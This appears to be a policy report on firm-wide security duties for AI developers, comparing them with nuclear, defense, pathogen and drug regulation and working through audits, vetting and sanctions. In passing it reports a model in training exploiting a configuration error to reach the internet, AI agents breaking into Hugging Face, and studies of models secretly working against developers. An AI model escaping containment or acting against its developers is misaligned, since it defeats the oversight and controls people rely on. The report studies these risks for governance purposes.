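It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for automated research, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This is sensible because the duty no longer depends on a close decision about each model. A company could likewise start vetting staff and securing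 buildings as soon as it is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold.

OpenAI has since proposed capability limits that might give companies more warning. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (December 1, 2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want companies to prove they have adequate safeguards each time their models are about to pass one of these limits. The limits would be based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text, along with other tests. Developers can forecast perplexity fairly well from the computing power and data they plan to use, so a company might know before training that a model would approach a limit.

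The measure has serious weaknesses, though. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much better at hacking while its score stayed the same. Outsiders also can't verify the scores OpenAI has published. OpenAI wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on whether people can monitor the model, which is a different question from whether somebody can steal it.

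### Changes that no threshold ordered

Some of the largest security changes of 2026 do not appear in any company's table of thresholds. In the clearest example, OpenAI reassigned a quarter of its production engineers in August, according to one unnamed source who spoke to Reuters. Critical capability in Astra may have made the move more urgent, but OpenAI's framework does not specify how many engineers to assign, and they were to work on the company's security infrastructure in general.

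According to the Reuters investigation in The Indian Express, employees often modified internal tools such as test sandboxes for their own work, and the changes were not always checked for security holes. A threshold for Astra could require that its sandbox be secure, but finding years of untested changes in shared tools takes engineers who are free to work across the company.

OpenAI's next security sprint was also not tied to one model. On November 2, the company announced that it would bring in Cathedral, the startup that had just publicized its break-in at Anthropic, to attack OpenAI's defenses using OpenAI's models.

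On November 18 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, a fuller account of its safeguards that covers models from research through internal use to release. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* summarizes the main changes. Environments for training frontier models no longer have live internet access and sit inside several layers of isolation. A system called the Control Room can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs its models, so research teams do not have to provide their own off switch.

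The same account describes how a model in training exploited a configuration error on September 20 to gain limited internet access. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models for 11 days because they depended on similar defenses.

Once a model is in internal use at OpenAI, employees can give it access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. OpenAI says it then relies more on the model's good behavior, system-level protections and live monitoring to prevent leaks. A disloyal employee could misuse that access, so the company needs to monitor its employees as well as the model.

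OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, proposes a more formal check, requiring companies to prepare structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move the decision earlier, but each check would still cover only one run, so a company might describe its shared defenses repeatedly, as in the EU's Model Reports.

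Anthropic's decision to delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks came even earlier. InfoCom reports that the company said the decision was unrelated to any security incident. A capability test of the new model could not have prompted the delay, because the model did not exist yet.

### Paying for security in proportion to danger

The best argument for thresholds, which Google makes openly, is that strong security is expensive and many models don't need it. A stolen model that was good at cyberattacks might interest a well-resourced state, but Google expects automated defenses and social adaptation to limit the damage. It therefore thinks SL3 or SL4 would hold back innovation too much. Google does recommend SL4 for a model that could automate all of the company's AI research, despite the lost innovation, because whoever stole it might soon build a much more powerful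 one.

Without thresholds, a company would have to choose one security level for everything. At SL4, researchers working on a harmless small model would face controls meant for a potential weapon, and some would try to get around them. SL2 would leave the company's most dangerous model badly protected. A fixed level would also heavily burden small developers, whom Anthropic wants regulators to spare from unnecessary compliance work.

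Thresholds can also help the people inside a company who want better security. A security chief who asks for general funding competes with every product team. If the next model may not launch without certain controls, the chief can point to a deadline that management has already accepted. Anthropic considers this kind of pressure a past success of its policy. The ASL-3 preparations support the claim, because the planned controls covered staff computers, suppliers and buildings, where improvements might otherwise have been delayed.

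Tying security to a model's capabilities works better for some controls than for others. A company can save a lot of money by waiting to build an isolated network until it expects a very dangerous model. Postponing background checks, good login systems and exit procedures saves much less, and these controls take time to become effective.

Competition also weakens the link between how dangerous a model is and how well it is protected. Google and Anthropic both argue that strong security does limited good if other developers with similar models don't adopt it, since a thief can steal from the least protected company. That is true, but it gives every company a reason to wait for the others. OpenAI argues in its December proposal that common standards would keep careful companies from falling behind.

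OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also urges governments to adopt a broader duty, that developers "secure the systems they control". The duty would cover companies that only host other developers' models. These companies may hold copies of the weights without ever running a capability test.

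## How do nuclear, defense, biological and drug regulators divide security between firm and product?

OpenAI's proposed duty to secure whatever systems a developer controls would be new for AI companies, but operators of American nuclear plants have had a similar duty for decades. Regulators of nuclear power, classified defense work, dangerous pathogens and medicines mostly make the organization responsible for preventing theft and guarding against disloyal staff. Drug regulators rely more on requirements for the product than the others do.

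### Nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can certify a reactor design, and different companies can then build it. The certificate mainly covers engineering and does not allow anyone to run a reactor. To run one, a company needs an operating license for a particular plant, and the license requires it to follow the security rules in 10 CFR Part 73. The company must have guards, barriers and alarms that can protect the plant against a type of attack the NRC defines in advance, and the NRC must approve its security plan.

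That plan must also include a program for deciding who may move around the plant without an escort, according to *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations. The program covers guards, the officials who do the vetting, and anyone whose job lets them affect the plant's safety or security electronically, even remotely.

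The operator checks an applicant's identity, credit record and criminal history, speaks to references outside the family, and asks about the last three years of employment. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist also assesses the applicant. If another plant has refused someone access, the operator can't let that person in, even with an escort, until they complete the full process.

The checks continue after hiring. Workers must report worrying behavior by colleagues and any arrest of their own. An official must reconsider an arrested worker's access on the day the report arrives. The operator repeats the criminal and credit checks every five years, or every three for guards, reactor operators and the IT staff who secure the plant's networks. At least every 31 days, a manager must re-approve the list of people allowed into the plant's most critical areas and keep only those who still need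 access.

A worker who is refused access must be told why and can ask for an impartial internal review, but stays out during the review. The operator must also have the whole program audited about every two years by people independent of it.

New nuclear plant operators must have an access authorization program running before any fuel arrives. Under newer licensing rules, the deadline is the first loading of fuel into the reactor, according to eCFR's *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*. The equivalent for an AI company would be to vet its staff before saving the first checkpoint of a dangerous model.

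The license also lets the NRC change the rules for plants that are already running. NRC's *Access Authorization* describes how, within days of the September 11 attacks, the agency told operators to tighten their vetting. In January and April 2003 it issued orders on access, guard training and the attackers a plant must withstand. The NRC finished approving every operator's revised plans on October 29, 2004, 18 months after the April orders, according to Federal Register's *Power Reactor Security Requirements* (2009). No new American reactor started up between 1996 and 2016, so a rule that applied only to new approvals would have had almost no effect.

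When a licensee fails in its duties, the NRC can fine it, order changes, or suspend or revoke its license. In 1987 the agency ordered the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania to shut down because control room operators had been sleeping on duty, not because of the reactors' design.

A nuclear license covers a plant, not a whole corporation. A company with six plants needs security at all six, but the rules cover its head office only where people there can affect a plant.

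### Classified contracts

US defense regulators examine the company itself more closely. A contractor can't see classified information until the government has given it a facility clearance, which 32 CFR Part 117 calls an "entity eligibility determination". The company must have a record of integrity and lawful conduct, enough cleared employees to run its security, and no unacceptable degree of foreign ownership or control. Its senior manager, security officer and insider threat official each need a personal clearance. Other directors or major owners need one too, unless the government lets the board formally exclude them from classified information.

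A company can't apply for a clearance on its own. A government agency or a cleared contractor has to sponsor it, and the work must meet a government need.

In defense, the closest equivalent to product approval is the individual contract, which determines the classified information the company needs. Even if the company has a facility clearance, each employee needs a personal clearance, a need to know, and a signed nondisclosure agreement to read that information. The company also can't have employees cleared just in case it needs them later.

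The insider threat official must set up a program that gathers, combines and reports signs that someone may be an insider threat. Contractors needed a written plan for the program by November 30, 2016, according to DCSA's *ISL 2016-02* (2016), guidance from the Pentagon's security agency. The program is meant to combine the kinds of evidence that the EU code lets an AI company leave in separate departments. According to eCFR's *Procedures*, a corporate family can run a single program under one official, but each cleared company in the family must appoint that person separately.

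The government reviews contractors regularly, sometimes without warning, and may examine every area under their control. Contractors must also inspect themselves at least once a year, and a senior manager must certify the result in writing. eCFR's *Insider threat program* makes government agencies responsible for checking that contractors have an insider threat program. Nuclear operators that hold clearances must also have one and must monitor users on classified computer systems, according to NRC's *Insider Threat Program for Licensees*.

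A defense contractor's home office needs a clearance at least as high as the highest held by any of its sites. This resembles a rule that an AI company should secure the systems around its most dangerous model to the standard that model requires.

The rules also allow a limited clearance for a single, narrowly defined contract. The agency requesting it must show a compelling need and accept the risk, and the company must still meet the other clearance requirements. Even one contract can therefore require the government to judge the company's owners and managers. That works because the rules list in advance what the government will examine, so the agency doesn't have to write company-wide conditions for each contract.

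If security fails, the government can invalidate a company's clearance, which stops the company from winning new classified contracts but lets existing work continue if the customer agrees. If the company can't or won't protect classified information, the government can revoke the clearance, and the company must return or dispose of all its classified material. An AI regulator would probably find invalidation more useful, because it puts pressure on a company without immediately cutting off everyone who depends on it.

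### Certifying only the enclave

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), a Pentagon program, covers less sensitive information, such as unclassified technical drawings. Level 1 has 15 requirements, Level 2 has 110, and Level 3 adds another 24. Under the program's contracting rule, officials can't award or extend a contract unless the contractor has a current passing assessment at the required level, according to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024).

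The certificate covers an information system, which may be a small part of the company. Under eCFR's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the contractor specifies which equipment is in scope before an assessment. A manufacturer with 2,000 employees, of whom 60 work on military drawings, can put the drawings on a separate network for those 60 and leave the other 1,940 people's computers out of scope. Even an ordinary office computer can connect to that network and stay out of scope, as long as it only displays the network's screen output and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements.

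However, anything that protects the enclave is also in scope, even if it never holds a drawing. If the company's main login system controls who can enter the enclave, the assessor has to examine that system against the relevant requirements. The same applies to an outside firm that stores the enclave's passwords or security logs. A contractor that wants a small assessment therefore has to make the enclave independent first.

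This rule would settle much of the argument over whether an AI company can confine its security duties to an enclave. The company could draw a tight boundary but would have to include the shared services the enclave relies on. It could also nest one enclave inside another, since CMMC allows a Level 3 enclave within a Level 2 one.

CMMC's personnel requirements are weaker. Under personnel security, the standard behind Level 2 requires only that companies screen people before they get access and protect the information when they leave or change jobs. A separate requirement covers training on insider threats. The standard has nothing comparable to the nuclear industry's psychological assessments or monthly access lists.

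CMMC applies only to unclassified systems and doesn't change the rules for classified work, according to *Scope of subpart* in the Pentagon's acquisition regulation. A contractor that does both kinds of work may therefore need a CMMC certificate for one network and a security clearance for the whole company. The government accepts a walled-off network for unclassified drawings, but for classified information it also checks who owns and runs the business. The weights of a model that could help design pathogens seem closer to classified information than to unclassified drawings.

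If government assessors find that a contractor has let its security lapse, the Pentagon records the contractor as out of compliance and can use the usual remedies under the contract. The contractor can still sell to other customers.

The program began in November 2025 and was due to require outside audits from November 10, 2026, but the Pentagon suspended that phase in July 2026. Small suppliers had complained of long waits for auditors and costs in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, as CNA's *Pentagon pauses cyber audit rule blamed for supplier exits* (2026) reported. The suspension was still in force at the end of August, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026).

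The security requirements did not change. Contractors still have to protect the information, and the Pentagon would rely on self-assessments and some government-led ones, according to Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* (2026). During the pause, officials can't demand outside assessments at Level 2 or government assessments at Level 3, according to National Law Review's *CMMC Phase 2* (2026).

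Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared seven American security regimes for RAND and found that they work less well when verification or another basic element is underdeveloped. CMMC, the Defense Department's cybersecurity certification program for contractors, will test that finding. Its costs are a poor guide to how heavy a burden audits would be for a large AI developer, since $300,000 is a lot for a machine shop and very little for a company that spends $1 billion a year on research.

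### Dangerous pathogens

Under 42 CFR Part 73, a laboratory must register with the US government before it can possess certain dangerous organisms and toxins, such as Ebola virus or the bacterium that causes anthrax. The registration lasts up to three years and covers specific agents and activities at a particular location. To work with another listed pathogen, the laboratory has to amend its registration. The government decides which agents are dangerous enough to list, but it doesn't approve each one as a product.

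The laboratory must appoint a responsible official and write a security plan to prevent theft, loss and release. Each person with access needs government approval, which depends on an FBI security risk assessment and lasts up to three years. Anyone who could get hold of the biological agent counts as having access, even if they never handle it.

The laboratory must therefore be registered, and even a well-run laboratory can let only individually approved scientists handle the agent. The government makes the first decision about whether to trust a scientist, whereas in the nuclear industry the operator decides whether to trust a worker.

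For the most dangerous agents, known as Tier 1, the laboratory must also assess whether staff are suitable before giving them access, and continue to assess them afterward. Registering a single Tier 1 agent can therefore add to the laboratory's duties regarding its staff, much as a model reaching a capability threshold could at an AI company.

A laboratory must report a theft, loss or release immediately. The government can then suspend or revoke its registration, and violations can lead to fines or prosecution. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires a developer to report stolen weights only if the theft results in death or injury.

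Approval can also exempt a product from this system. Medicines containing a listed toxin, such as approved botulinum toxin injections, are exempt when people use them as the drug laws allow. Regulators have already judged the finished product, and a vial contains very little toxin.

### A drug approval that depends on the factory

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each new drug separately, on evidence that it is safe and effective for a particular use. Federal law also requires the agency to refuse a drug if the facilities and controls used to make it are inadequate. The FDA can inspect the factory before deciding, and a company that doesn't allow the inspection can lose the approval. Bad record-keeping by the manufacturer can therefore lead the FDA to reject a drug that did well in trials.

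For as long as they make drugs, manufacturers must also follow the good manufacturing practice rules in 21 CFR Parts 210 and 211, which cover staff training, equipment, testing and records. The law treats drugs made in violation of these rules as adulterated, even when nobody has found a defect in them.

When the FDA finds serious problems at a drug factory, it can send a warning letter, block imports or go to court. It can also withhold approval of new applications that name the factory until the company fixes the problems. One badly run factory can therefore delay several drugs, including some it has not started making.

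Drug approval is the clearest case of a product approval tied to a site-wide duty. Congress made problems at the factory a ground for refusing a drug, so a company can't object that its cleaning records are irrelevant. The FDA can also inspect the factory when no application is pending, using general rules that already apply. Approval gives the manufacturer a deadline and a strong reason to comply, but the duty doesn't come from the approval. If the company withdraws one drug, the factory still has to follow the rules for the others.

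An AI law could copy this design. A regulator could refuse to approve a model because the company's login system was weak, while a separate standard required the company to keep that system secure all year.

Manufacturing rules mainly protect the quality of drugs. To prevent the theft of narcotics, the US relies mostly on registering manufacturing sites with the Drug Enforcement Administration. A manufacturer must register each place where it makes controlled drugs, keep effective safeguards against theft, and report a theft within one business day of discovering it. The agency also expects manufacturers to screen employees who will work around the drugs.

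### What the five regimes have in common

| Regime | What the product decision covers | What the organization's authorization covers | When security fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear plants | The reactor design | Guards, access, vetting and audits at one plant | Orders, fines, suspension or loss of the license |
| Classified work | No product approval; each contract defines the information needed | Owners, managers, security staff and the insider threat program | A bar on new classified contracts, or loss of the clearance |
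| CMMC | No product approval; the contract sets the level | The systems that hold the information or protect it | Loss of certified status and contract remedies |
| Pathogens | No product approval; the government lists the agents | One location, its security plan, and the agents and activities it names | Suspension or loss of registration, fines, prosecution |
| Drugs | Safety, effectiveness and whether the factory is adequate | The site's manufacturing practice; for narcotics, security against theft | Warning letters, import bans, refusal of new drugs from the site |

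The organization's authorization usually applies to a specific site. That suits reactors and laboratories, because a thief or an accomplice normally has to go there to get the dangerous material. An AI company's data center could be licensed in the same way, but an employee in another city might be able to access the weights through the company's login system. This problem is better handled by the clearance rules, which cover the people in charge, and the CMMC rules, which cover the systems that protect the information.

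The nuclear, security clearance and pathogen regimes all combine a standing program at the organization with a separate decision about each person. None relies on promises about a particular reactor design or bacterial strain to keep staff trustworthy.

### Where AI companies are different

A reactor operator can detect a missing fuel assembly by counting those that remain. Copying a weight file costs almost nothing and leaves the original in place, so a count would not reveal the theft. Pathogens are more like weights than fuel is, because a thief can take a trace from a vial and grow more. Classified documents are closer still, since they can be photographed. Defense rules may therefore be a better model for AI than nuclear rules, at least for theft. But a contractor that loses its clearance can return only the copies it knows about.

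AI research is more open than work at nuclear plants or in weapons programs. Researchers publish papers, change employers and discuss ideas in large chat channels. The pathogen rules strictly control the organisms, but scientists still publish much of their work, which suggests that a regulator can tolerate some openness. An AI company could likewise guard its weights strictly while leaving some of its research open. But that would do little to protect its unpublished training methods. The closest model for those is the need-to-know rule, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect to reduce productivity.

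AI staff often work on several models at once, much as contract workers in the nuclear industry move from plant to plant. Nuclear operators can rely on one another's vetting. If one learns something that casts doubt on a worker, it must notify the other operators that have given that worker access, and it must do so the same day. Each plant still decides who may enter its critical areas. An AI company could likewise vet an engineer once and keep a list for each model of who may access its weights, reviewed monthly. The vetting would be a duty of the company, and the list could be a condition on the model.

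The government also has less leverage over AI companies than over defense contractors. It owns the secrets it shares with a contractor, so it can stop sharing them, and it is usually the customer. An AI developer owns its weights and can earn most of its money from other customers. A security duty that came only with government contracts would not cover a developer that didn't want those contracts.

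None of these vetting systems was designed for AI agents that can open files and run code. CMMC treats a program acting for a person as a user, so its access rules also apply to agents. But an agent has no employment or credit history to check, and a psychological interview wouldn't be useful. An AI company would have to test its agents and restrict their access, as well as vet the people who instruct them.

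## How could a regulator check and enforce a security duty on the whole firm?

A security duty on a whole AI company does little unless someone checks whether the company meets it and can act when it doesn't. In their RAND study of American security regimes, Mitch and colleagues propose four ways to check and enforce such a duty for AI developers. Three create a body that can find a company out of compliance, while the fourth leaves that decision to the company.

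### Four ways to run the checks

| Option | Who assesses | Why a company would comply | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Inspectors from a new institute in the Commerce Department, with government hackers testing the riskiest developers | The law requires it, with fines and suspensions | Cost to industry, and a shortage of expert officials |
| Authorization for federal use | An accredited private firm that the developer picks; a government office decides | Access to federal customers | A developer can do without those customers |
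| Industry certification | Accredited private auditors; a committee of the consortium decides | Reputation and pressure from peers | Members write their own standards and can stay out |
| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody, unless the company asks | Its own interest, plus free help | Uneven security across the industry |

Under the first option, Congress would let the institute sort developers into three tiers by the amount of computing used to train a model, with the top tier starting above 10^26 operations. A developer's tier would therefore depend on the model, but the company would submit the security plan. Inspectors could visit its sites, interview its executives and compare the plan with what staff actually do. Such a regime needs steady political support. The US program for securing chemical plants went more than a decade without updating its cybersecurity guidance, and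 officials can no longer enforce the program because its legal authority expired in 2023.

The White House budget office could start the second option with a policy memo, without waiting for Congress. But the required security level would depend on the government data a model handles. A model that sorts personnel files might need only SL1 to SL3, even if a thief could use the same model to design a pathogen.

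The American electricity industry has tried something like the third option. For years an industry group ran voluntary reliability standards, which some companies did not fully follow. The group asked for legal powers, and Congress granted them in 2005. Under the fourth option, the government would write technical standards with industry, share intelligence about spies, and offer to test defenses and screen staff.

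Mitch and colleagues rate the first option best for security but most burdensome for industry. These ratings are judgments, since the team found too little public data to tell which existing regimes produce the best security. Few of their 17 interviews were with current employees of AI companies. Only the first option can bind a developer that doesn't want to take part, so a real firm-wide duty would need it or something close. The regulator could still hire private assessors for routine work.

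An AI regulator would also have few companies to watch. The US health privacy law covers more than a million organizations, and the office that enforces it had 60 investigators at one point. If there were ten AI developers, a regulator with 60 inspectors could assign six to each.

### What each kind of evidence proves

| Evidence | What the supervisor learns | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | What the company has promised, and who is responsible | Whether anyone does it |
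| Control testing | Whether the sampled controls worked that day | Untested controls and later failures |
| Red-team exercise, a staged attack | At least one way in, if the team finds one | Routes the team lacked the time or skill to find |
| Tests of staff conduct | How some employees react to a staged approach | Somebody already working for a spy agency |
| Access logs | Which accounts opened which files | Who was at the keyboard, and theft that looks like work |
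| Incident records | What the company noticed, and how fast | What it never noticed |

A supervisor can at least use documents to learn whom to question. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the EU code makes companies assign four kinds of responsibility for risk, including assurance. But companies are poor judges of their own compliance. The Pentagon used to let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, and auditors who examined a sample in 2019 found that some lacked multifactor login.

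To test a control, an assessor might take the last 50 people who left the company and check whether any of their accounts still work. Automated scans are cheaper but less reliable. In the payment card industry, some scanners missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates anyway. Some AI controls have no agreed test. Mitch and colleagues compared 126 measures from SL2 to SL4 with existing standards and found no detailed standard for several, including vetting investors.

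How much a red-team exercise finds depends heavily on how long it lasts. Commercial exercises typically last two to three months, while CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, spent eight months attacking one federal agency's network as a foreign state would. Government teams can also use classified reports to copy the methods of particular spy agencies. However, CISA lost red-team staff in 2025, and AI companies may not want officials inside their networks. Mitch and colleagues suggest starting with joint exercises in which the attackers and the company's defenders work openly together.

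Staff tests are weaker evidence than they look. If a company sends fake bribe offers to 40 randomly chosen employees and all 40 report them, the result is still statistically compatible with about 7 percent of staff not reporting a bribe, or more than 140 people in a company of 2,000. Staff will also behave better than usual if they suspect a test.

Logs can also be wrong, as Google's were when a colleague scanned Linwei Ding's badge for him. A supervisor should therefore compare several records, such as badge scans and login locations. But the volume of records can make this difficult. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, three outside researchers had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a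 human researcher's.

Incident records are the hardest to interpret, because a company that reports nothing may have excellent defenses or may not be looking for intrusions. RAND's first option would therefore also require quarterly figures on how quickly a company detects and responds to them. If the regulator punishes every reported incident, it will probably receive fewer reports. Confidential reports from employees can help the regulator find what managers leave out.

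### A clean audit and a hidden spy

None of these methods is good at finding a disloyal employee with a legitimate job. Control tests check whether the company's rules work, and a careful spy breaks few of them. If auditors examine the access records of 50 out of 2,000 employees and one employee is stealing, the sample has a 2.5 percent chance of including her. Even if it does, her records may show only files that her job allows her to open.

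If audits rarely expose spies, a clean audit barely lowers the chance that a company has one. For example, using invented figures, if 5 percent of companies have an undetected spy and an audit would expose one spy in ten, the chance that a company has a spy after a clean audit is (0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95), or about 4.5 percent.

An audit is much better at establishing how far a spy could get. Assessors can count the people who are able to copy weights, check that two of them must approve each copy, and measure how quickly an attempted copy triggers an alarm. A supervisor who wants protection against insiders should probably prioritize these checks.

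### Keeping the findings secret

A regulator that collected security plans, scan results and incident reports from every leading developer would become a target itself, because those records would help a thief steal from any of them. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would go further and let the government demand the weights, which would create another copy to guard.

The regulator can avoid much of this risk by collecting less. Inspectors could read the most sensitive files on the company's premises, as Illinois will let developers require of private auditors, and take away only their conclusions. They would rarely need the weights. The regulator should hold its own staff and networks to a standard at least as strict as the one it enforces.

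Customers and the public also need some information. A short public statement could give the date and scope of the assessment, what the assessors left out, and how many serious problems remain, without describing them. RAND's first option would also include an anonymized annual report on the whole industry. But the top tier has only a handful of developers, so readers might easily guess which one had a particular problem.

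### Vetting without a passport test

A firm-wide duty to vet staff conflicts with laws that protect workers. In California, employers can't ask about criminal history on an initial job application, so a developer there would have to check it later in hiring. Continuous monitoring also collects a lot of personal information, so a regulator that requires it should limit what companies keep and who sees it.

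Government help with vetting raises the issue of nationality. Mitch and colleagues consider extending security clearances to AI researchers in sensitive roles, but only US citizens can get them, and the field relies heavily on researchers born abroad. A lighter check for links to foreign intelligence could include foreign nationals, although the government would need new legal authority to run it. The lighter check seems better for most roles, because nationality is only a rough guide to risk. An American with large debts may be easier to bribe than a foreign colleague without any. Giving the same check to everyone with the same access also helps protect the company against discrimination claims.

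Any screening will flag innocent people. If it catches 90 percent of spies and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, a company with 2,000 employees and one spy would get about 20 false alarms. Mitch and colleagues suggest that an agency could return only a pass or fail, as it might for chemical workers. An employee who fails would need a way to learn the reason and challenge it, as nuclear workers have.

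### One supervisory year

Suppose the company from the earlier example, with models A to E behind one login system, has 2,000 employees. A law similar to RAND's first option would require the company to protect everything it holds at the level its most dangerous model needs. In January that level is SL3.

The year starts with a baseline assessment. The company submits one security plan for all five models and a list of every set of weights it holds. Assessors compare the plan with the 262 controls in RAND's SL3 framework. The company claims to have 250 of them in place. The assessors test 50 of those at random and five don't work, which suggests that about 25 of the 250 are faulty.

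One of the five is critical, because an old checkpoint of model C is on a research server that was missing from the list. The company has 30 days to deal with it and 90 days to screen several login administrators hired before background checks began. It meets both deadlines, and the supervisor has needed one assessment instead of five.

In May the company announces that it will start training model F in September and expects F to need SL4. RAND estimates that even SL3 takes longer than that to put in place, so the whole company can't realistically reach SL4 in time. The supervisor could postpone the training, perhaps for a year, but instead lets the company train F in an enclave, on condition that every system the enclave depends on reaches SL4 before training starts. The enclave takes its staff list from the main login system, so the company has to strengthen that system first, which also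 benefits models A to E.

The supervisor has a harder job with F than it had in January. It has no numbered list of SL4 controls like RAND's for SL3, so it must judge for itself whether the company's plan is good enough, and two competent inspectors might disagree. A government red team starts work in July, but an exercise as long as CISA's would not finish until the following March, six months after training begins.

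In October, a quarterly test uncovers the failed control. Former staff and contractors still have 37 working accounts because a software update in August broke the link between the personnel database and the login system. Three of the accounts can open the storage for A to E, and one can enter F's enclave. The logs show no sign that anyone used the accounts, but that is reassuring only if the logs are complete and unaltered.

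The supervisor gives the company 30 days to repair the link. Until then, staff must check departures by hand every day and make no new copies of F beyond the checkpoints that training requires. In November a retest shows that two more former employees can still log in. The supervisor fines the company $2 million and suspends F's training until the company passes another test, which it does in December. Models A to E stay on sale throughout.

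If the duty had applied only to F, the supervisor could have demanded action on the one account that reached the enclave, but probably not on the three that opened the storage for the other models. The quarterly tests also mattered, because a control that breaks at a random moment goes unnoticed for six months on average if the company tests it once a year, and for about six weeks if it tests every quarter.

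### From a repair deadline to a lost license

These are the main sanctions a regulator could use against the whole company, from mildest to most severe:

| Sanction | What the company faces | Customers of released models |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective action plan | Deadlines and monthly check-ins | Notice nothing |
| Public notice | The regulator names the company and the failure | Keep the service and can reconsider it |
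| Fine | A penalty that grows with severity and delay | Keep the service, perhaps at a higher price |
| Freeze on new work | No new training or launches until the repair | Keep current models but wait longer for better ones |
| Suspension of a service | Named models go offline | Lose access, perhaps at short notice |
| Loss of license | The company must stop its AI business | Lose every model |

Mitch and colleagues found that regulators in other industries use their strongest powers sparingly and usually let companies fix a problem first. This approach suits security because the aim is to get controls working. A public notice should normally wait until the company has fixed the weakness, because publishing it earlier would show thieves where to look.

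Under their example scale, fines for the worst failures start at $10 million and grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap of 2 percent of annual revenue. A company with $500 million in revenue would reach its cap on the first day. A company with $20 billion in revenue would take another 78 days to reach its cap of $400 million, and might decide that finishing a model first was worth the fine.

Taking a released model offline, as the export restrictions did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, mainly hurts customers and does little to prevent theft. A long suspension could make theft more likely if the company lost revenue and laid off people who knew its systems. A freeze on new work is usually a better response to a security failure. It sets the company back against its rivals and stops it from creating more weights it can't protect, but doesn't affect existing customers.

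Even after revoking a license, the regulator would have to make sure that someone guarded or deleted the weights. Under the weaker options, the strongest sanction is losing federal authorization or a certificate, and ordinary customers could keep using the company's services.

### Small firms and open research

RAND's first option covers more developers than its focus on high-risk models suggests. Even companies that train models with fewer than 10^23 operations would have to register them and meet baseline controls, although they could certify their own compliance. Mitch and colleagues say the baseline could roughly match SL3. If a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million, one of 10^23 costs about $100,000, which a university department might spend on an experiment. Requiring anything like 262 controls for that model would be absurd.

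A better rule would set a much higher threshold and, like the EU code, exempt models weaker than those anyone can download. It would still need to cover small models with a specific dangerous ability, such as designing pathogens. For small companies that remain covered, the government could offer free advice and training, as it does for small defense contractors. Many of those contractors still find the rules too expensive, so advice and training alone won't solve the problem.

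A security duty could also do less visible harm to open research. An inspector may be blamed for a leaked secret, but never for a useful paper that a nervous company decided not to publish. To limit this harm, the law could protect only techniques that the company has formally classified as secret, and give the company's reviewers a short deadline for objecting to a publication. Model weights that researchers intend to publish need little protection against theft, except perhaps while the researchers are still testing whether publication is safe.

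### The White House accord and its outside auditors

The United States has so far settled for something closer to self-regulation. On September 29, 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (his preferred name for AI). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the one-page voluntary accord asks each company for four layers of checks. The company monitors its models during training and use, an internal team makes sure the monitoring works, an independent outsider assesses it, and a board committee oversees everything. In form, this is a duty on the company, since one team and one committee can cover all its models. But the controls target what models do, such as hacking or helping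 with biological weapons. They would apparently cover staff vetting and the theft of weights only if a company or its auditor chose to include them.

Kumari explains in *US AI accord* that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method, and that the companies are to develop standards together. It also doesn't define who is qualified to assess a company or what independence requires. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could therefore keep the same promise with very different levels of rigor. She runs a firm that sells such assessments, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but her criticism is sound. An assessor who helped design a company's controls, for example, should not judge them.

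On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside research organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and said this supported its commitments under the accord. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors can get unreleased checkpoints, source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners but noted that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September.

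Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve the individual assessors and choose which of its staff they speak to. It can also withhold information from Apollo for security reasons or to protect intellectual property. Approving assessors is reasonable, because an outsider with access to checkpoints becomes an insider, and the company should vet her like one. Choosing which staff they speak to is harder to defend, because OpenAI may leave out an employee who knows that the login system is broken.

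The four assignments also have little to do with theft. According to ITPro, Apollo is studying whether models could secretly work against their developers, and METR is assessing alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire is analyzing models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. None of them appears to be assigned to test background checks or count the people who can copy weights.

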